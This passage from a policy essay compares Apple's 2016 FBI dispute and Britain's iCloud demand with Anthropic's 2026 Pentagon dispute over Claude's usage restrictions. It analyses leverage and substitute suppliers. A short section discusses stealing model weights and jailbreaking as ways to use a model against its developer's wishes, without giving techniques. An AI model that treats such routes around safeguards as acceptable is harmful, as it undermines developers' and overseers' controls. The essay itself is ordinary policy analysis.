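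They also argued that in each dispute, changing a safety feature for one powerful user creates weaknesses for everyone. This was true of the Clipper chip and partly true of GovtOS, which Apple could have adapted to other phones in minutes. The argument fits the Anthropic dispute poorly, because the Pentagon wanted to delete two terms from its own contract, which would have left every other customer's Claude unchanged. Claude Gov was also separate from the commercial model, so the Pentagon could have had a retrained version without anyone else having to use it.

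In *The Pentagon punished Anthropic for red lines it accepted from OpenAI*, the journalist Byron Acohido (2026) placed both disputes in a series that began with the National Security Agency's collection of telephone records. He saw government pressure moving from cables to devices to models, and expected some reform to follow before surveillance moved on again. So far there has been little reform beyond a proposed limit on such designations in a defence bill. The series also obscures the fact that in the telephone and iPhone cases the government wanted information that a company carried or had locked up, whereas it wanted Claude to do work.

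### Staying out of it, or stopping it

A company that refuses to help a government do something may only want to stay out of it, or may want to prevent it from happening at all. If an outside supplier helps the government instead, the company can still stay out, and may find that easier, but it may no longer be able to prevent what the government wants to do.

Apple wanted to avoid writing GovtOS and to keep that kind of tool from existing. Azimuth's unlock achieved only the first, because Azimuth built such a tool itself. In Britain no outside supplier was involved, and Apple avoided building access for the government by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from new customers.

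Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations suggests that it mainly wanted to avoid taking part itself. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company trying to block military uses of AI would be unlikely to do. But in his January essay, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted, he called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". He evidently wanted to prevent mass surveillance with any company's model, though he pursued that goal by arguing for it publicly.

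The Pentagon's new suppliers did not undermine the first aim, because the military no longer uses Claude for the forbidden purposes or for almost anything else. Their effect on the second aim is less certain. They let the Pentagon get around one company's objection, but no public evidence shows that it has since used AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without a human decision. The FBI's success was easier to confirm because the phone was either locked or open.

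Pentagon officials accused Anthropic of wanting a veto, which would be an attempt to prevent the result. Anthropic disputes part of their evidence. According to Albergotti, Emil Michael asked Amodei in December whether Anthropic would refuse to help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft of the contract had allowed missile defence. The drafts could show what Anthropic offered in writing, but not what Amodei told Michael.

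Google's experience suggests that a company's decision to stay out may not last either. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Lee and colleagues recount that about a dozen resigned and Google did not renew the contract. The Pentagon continued without Google, and Maven grew into the system that Palantir now supplies for planning strikes. By the end of 2025 Google was supplying Gemini to the Pentagon.

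### The cases side by side

The British dispute belongs in the comparison because Britain, like the Pentagon, wanted something lasting.

| | Farook's iPhone, 2016 | iCloud data in Britain, from 2025 | Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government wanted | data from one phone, once | a lasting ability to read backups | a capable model for continuing work |
| What an outside supplier did | broke Apple's protections | no known supplier | replaced Anthropic's product |
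| Cost of the alternative | reportedly $900,000 | no alternative to price | not published |
| Time taken | six weeks from the court order | unresolved after almost two years | about seven months from Trump's order |
| Could the company close the gap? | yes, on updated phones | no gap to close | only by offering a better model |
| Means of pressure | court order | secret ministerial notice | contract demand, then punishment |
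| Pressure after the company refused | ended once the FBI had a supplier | continued, with a narrower notice | increased, although other suppliers existed |

The most important difference is that the FBI needed data from one particular phone, Farook's, so a supplier had to break Apple's product. The Pentagon needed a model that could analyse intelligence and help plan operations, and several companies already sold one. An AI developer is easier to replace in this respect, because its rivals advertise openly and nobody has to find a flaw in its product.

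Replacing a continuing service takes longer, however. The FBI needed Condor to work only once, so it didn't matter to the San Bernardino case that the tool soon stopped working on updated phones. The Pentagon needs a model that works every day and improves as its opponents' models do. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) reports that before the break, a senior official told Axios how hard it would be to sever ties with Anthropic. Even finding every use of a model takes effort. In March, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

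BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The months this took probably did less harm than the FBI's six-week wait might have done in an urgent case, because the Pentagon could keep using Claude during the transition, while the FBI could read nothing on the phone until the exploit worked.

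Because the Pentagon would keep using the model, it also cared a great deal about two contract terms. By Acohido's account, neither restriction had ever applied in practice. But either one could still cause trouble in the next operation, and commanders want to know beforehand whether it will. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", the Pentagon official told Albergotti. Apple's refusal created no such uncertainty, since the FBI wanted one search and knew exactly what Apple would not do.

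A phone maker can respond to an exploit by fixing the flaw, and Apple's software updates have repeatedly disabled the tools police buy. Anthropic has no similar way to remove ChatGPT as an alternative. It can only stay far enough ahead that customers lose something by leaving, and it has to do so again each time a rival improves.

The disputes ended differently mainly because the government used different means of pressure. Pym's order lapsed once the government no longer needed Apple's help, but a penalty can remain in force after the need has passed. In 2026 the main court fight began after the Pentagon had turned to other suppliers, because Anthropic was suing over the penalties. Reason had made a similar distinction before the deadline, calling an end to the contract "disappointing but not outrageous" while objecting to the threatened penalties.

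### A worked example of leverage

The effect of a substitute is easier to see with numbers. A company's leverage can be written as

leverage = value of its help − value of the best substitute + cost of switching.

Suppose that a model is worth 100 a year to a government agency. The best alternative is worth 60, and switching would cost 30 in security tests, staff training and lost time. If the developer withdrew its model, the agency would be worse off by

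100 − 60 + 30 = 70.

All of these numbers are invented, as are those in the table.

| Situation | Company's help | Best substitute | Switching cost | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large capability gap | 100 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Smaller gap | 100 | 85 | 30 | 45 |
| No gap | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Smaller gap, easier switching | 100 | 85 | 10 | 25 |

As the substitute improves from 60 to 85, the developer's leverage falls from 70 to 45. Even a perfect substitute leaves the developer with leverage of 30, because the agency still has to switch. In the San Bernardino case, the substitute went from almost worthless to almost perfect within days, and Apple's leverage fell to roughly the price of the exploit. Competing AI models usually catch up more gradually.

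Once the agency has moved, the switching cost discourages it from returning to the original developer. That developer's model may still be better by 15, but going back would cost another 30, so the agency would lose 15 by returning. The developer needs a new model worth more than 115 to win the work back. This may be why the National Security Agency was interested in Mythos while the Pentagon was giving up ordinary Claude models.

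The size of the real gap in February is harder to judge. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders called the leading models nearly interchangeable because users preferred the best one to lower-ranked rivals only about six times in ten. Yet Lawfare reported that a defence official had told Axios "we need them and we need them now", because "they are that good".

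Both could be right. Until that week, Claude was the only model approved for the Pentagon's classified work. An equally good rival was of little use on those networks until it was approved too. Much of Anthropic's leverage probably came from this head start, and it shrank as the Pentagon approved other models. The preference figure is also weak evidence of how models compare on long, difficult tasks, where the gaps between them tend to be larger.

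A government can make it easier to switch models by preparing in advance. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that the state own the software layer between its staff and the models. That layer would convert each model's output to a common format, assign tasks to models, keep the logs and require human approval before any action. The military could then replace a model without rebuilding everything around it. Wei and Shu would also test every system by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier withdrew or changed its policy.

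Their paper presents an argument but no experiment, though the Pentagon has moved in the same direction by using several suppliers. The design makes a substitute model easier to install but no better, so switching models would not help the state if every available model declined a task.

The formula also leaves out the government's power to punish the company. A large enough penalty could make a developer give in even when the government badly needs its model. Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not have to win in court if his threat was credible enough to change a company's behaviour, though it did not change Anthropic's.

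### Stolen weights and bypassed safeguards

The closest AI parallels to Azimuth's exploit are stealing a model's weights and getting around its safeguards. Both let someone use a company's product against the company's wishes, as the FBI did.

Stolen weights would let a government run a closed model without its developer's consent. The Pentagon had little need for stolen weights, because it could already have broken Anthropic's usage restrictions without the company knowing. Instead, it spent months trying to change the contract, which suggests that it wanted permission as well as technical access.

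Permission has practical value because large organisations cannot easily build official procedures on a secret breach of contract, which any of the staff or contractors involved might report. Amazon and Palantir, whose cloud and software brought Claude to classified users, would also gain little by helping a customer run an unlicensed copy of a business partner's product.

A stolen copy of a model would also become outdated. Whoever had it would get no later versions and no help from its developers, and a legally available model might match it within months. The FBI did not have this problem because the data on Farook's phone was not going to change.

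Bypassing safeguards, often called jailbreaking, means getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse. It does not remove a contract term, so it would not have solved the Pentagon's main problem. It would perhaps work only some of the time, and the developer may block the method in the model's next version. An unreliable method might be enough for someone who needs one answer, but a military system has to work predictably. Its owner would do better to ask a supplier for a model with fewer refusals or to retrain an open-weight one.

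The FBI was also legally entitled to search the phone that Azimuth's tool unlocked, because it had a warrant and the consent of the phone's owner. A government that takes a company's model weights has no comparable authority, so a lawful customer will usually prefer another supplier if one sells a good enough model. Theft makes more sense for a state that no leading developer will sell to, but even that state can download an open-weight model.

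Exploits could still matter when the government needs something that exists in only one place. If investigators wanted a suspect's encrypted conversations with an AI model, for example, another company's model would be useless. They would need the developer's help or a way to break in, much as the FBI did with Farook's phone.

### Objections to the analogy

One objection is that the companies might refuse together. The Clipper chip failed partly because industry broadly opposed it. In the invented example, if every closed rival also refused and the best remaining substitute fell from 85 to 60, the developer's leverage would rise from 45 back to 70.

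In 2026 the industry united against the penalty but not behind the restrictions. *Anthropic vs. DoW #5* lists three trade groups that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and their members include Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI. Yet OpenAI and Google also sold models to the Pentagon. A joint refusal is hard to sustain because one capable company can break it and win the contracts the others gave up. Schneier and Sanders said the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models by March. They did not say which models or what they were used for, so this shows that alternatives existed, but not that they could do what Claude was used for.

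A substitute AI model may also come with its own limits, which was not a concern with Condor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI's published contract terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If those limits hold, the Pentagon replaced one restricted model with another, and losing the contract did not defeat Anthropic's wider aim.

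OpenAI's limits are probably weaker than Anthropic's, because OpenAI also agreed to "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had rejected. Under that standard, a limit may do little more than restate current law, and the government has more say over what the law allows. Schneier and Sanders found it "entirely unclear" how Altman could keep his promise, given what Trump and Hegseth had said. Acohido therefore goes too far in concluding that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how much weaker OpenAI's limits are until the Pentagon wants to do something they might forbid.

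A refusal can also matter when it doesn't prevent anything, for example by winning customers. Big Technology's *Dario’s Choice and Anthropic’s Future* (2026) argued that the 2016 dispute had strengthened Apple's reputation for privacy for years afterwards and that Anthropic might gain similarly. Claude's app reached first place in Apple's App Store for the first time on the weekend after Trump's order, and it was downloaded 500,000 times worldwide on 28 February.

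Anthropic also said that its free users had grown by more than 60 percent since January and that its paying subscribers had more than doubled. The dispute cannot explain all of that growth, since some of it came before the ultimatum and Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl. Schneier and Sanders called the company's stance "primarily posturing" and thought the publicity might well be worth more than the lost contracts. Big Technology noted, however, that Anthropic faced penalties Apple never did. The risk of losing billions of dollars suggests that Anthropic's stance was more than advertising, even if it was also profitable.

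A refusal can also spread through staff, because a substitute model depends on the people who build it. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed petitions supporting Anthropic, according to Acohido, and some filed a brief in court. Irpan (2026) stressed in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that the signers acted in a personal capacity. Their employers kept selling to the Pentagon. Google's withdrawal from Maven shows that staff can change a company's decision, but they do not appear to have reversed OpenAI's or Google's in 2026.

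The legal effects may last longer. Apple's dispute ended without a ruling because the FBI no longer needed Apple, while Anthropic's dispute produced two rulings. Other developers can now study them to see how far each court would let a government go in punishing a refusal. Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case from groups including 149 former judges and several Catholic theologians. Neither ruling decided whether the military may use AI for the purposes Anthropic had forbidden.

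Schneier and Sanders thought Congress should decide this, and Rozenshtein agreed. Schneier and Sanders argued that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it needs new legal restrictions on those activities. The Pentagon can avoid one company's usage restriction by changing suppliers, but a law against a particular use would apply to any model it ran, including one it had downloaded.
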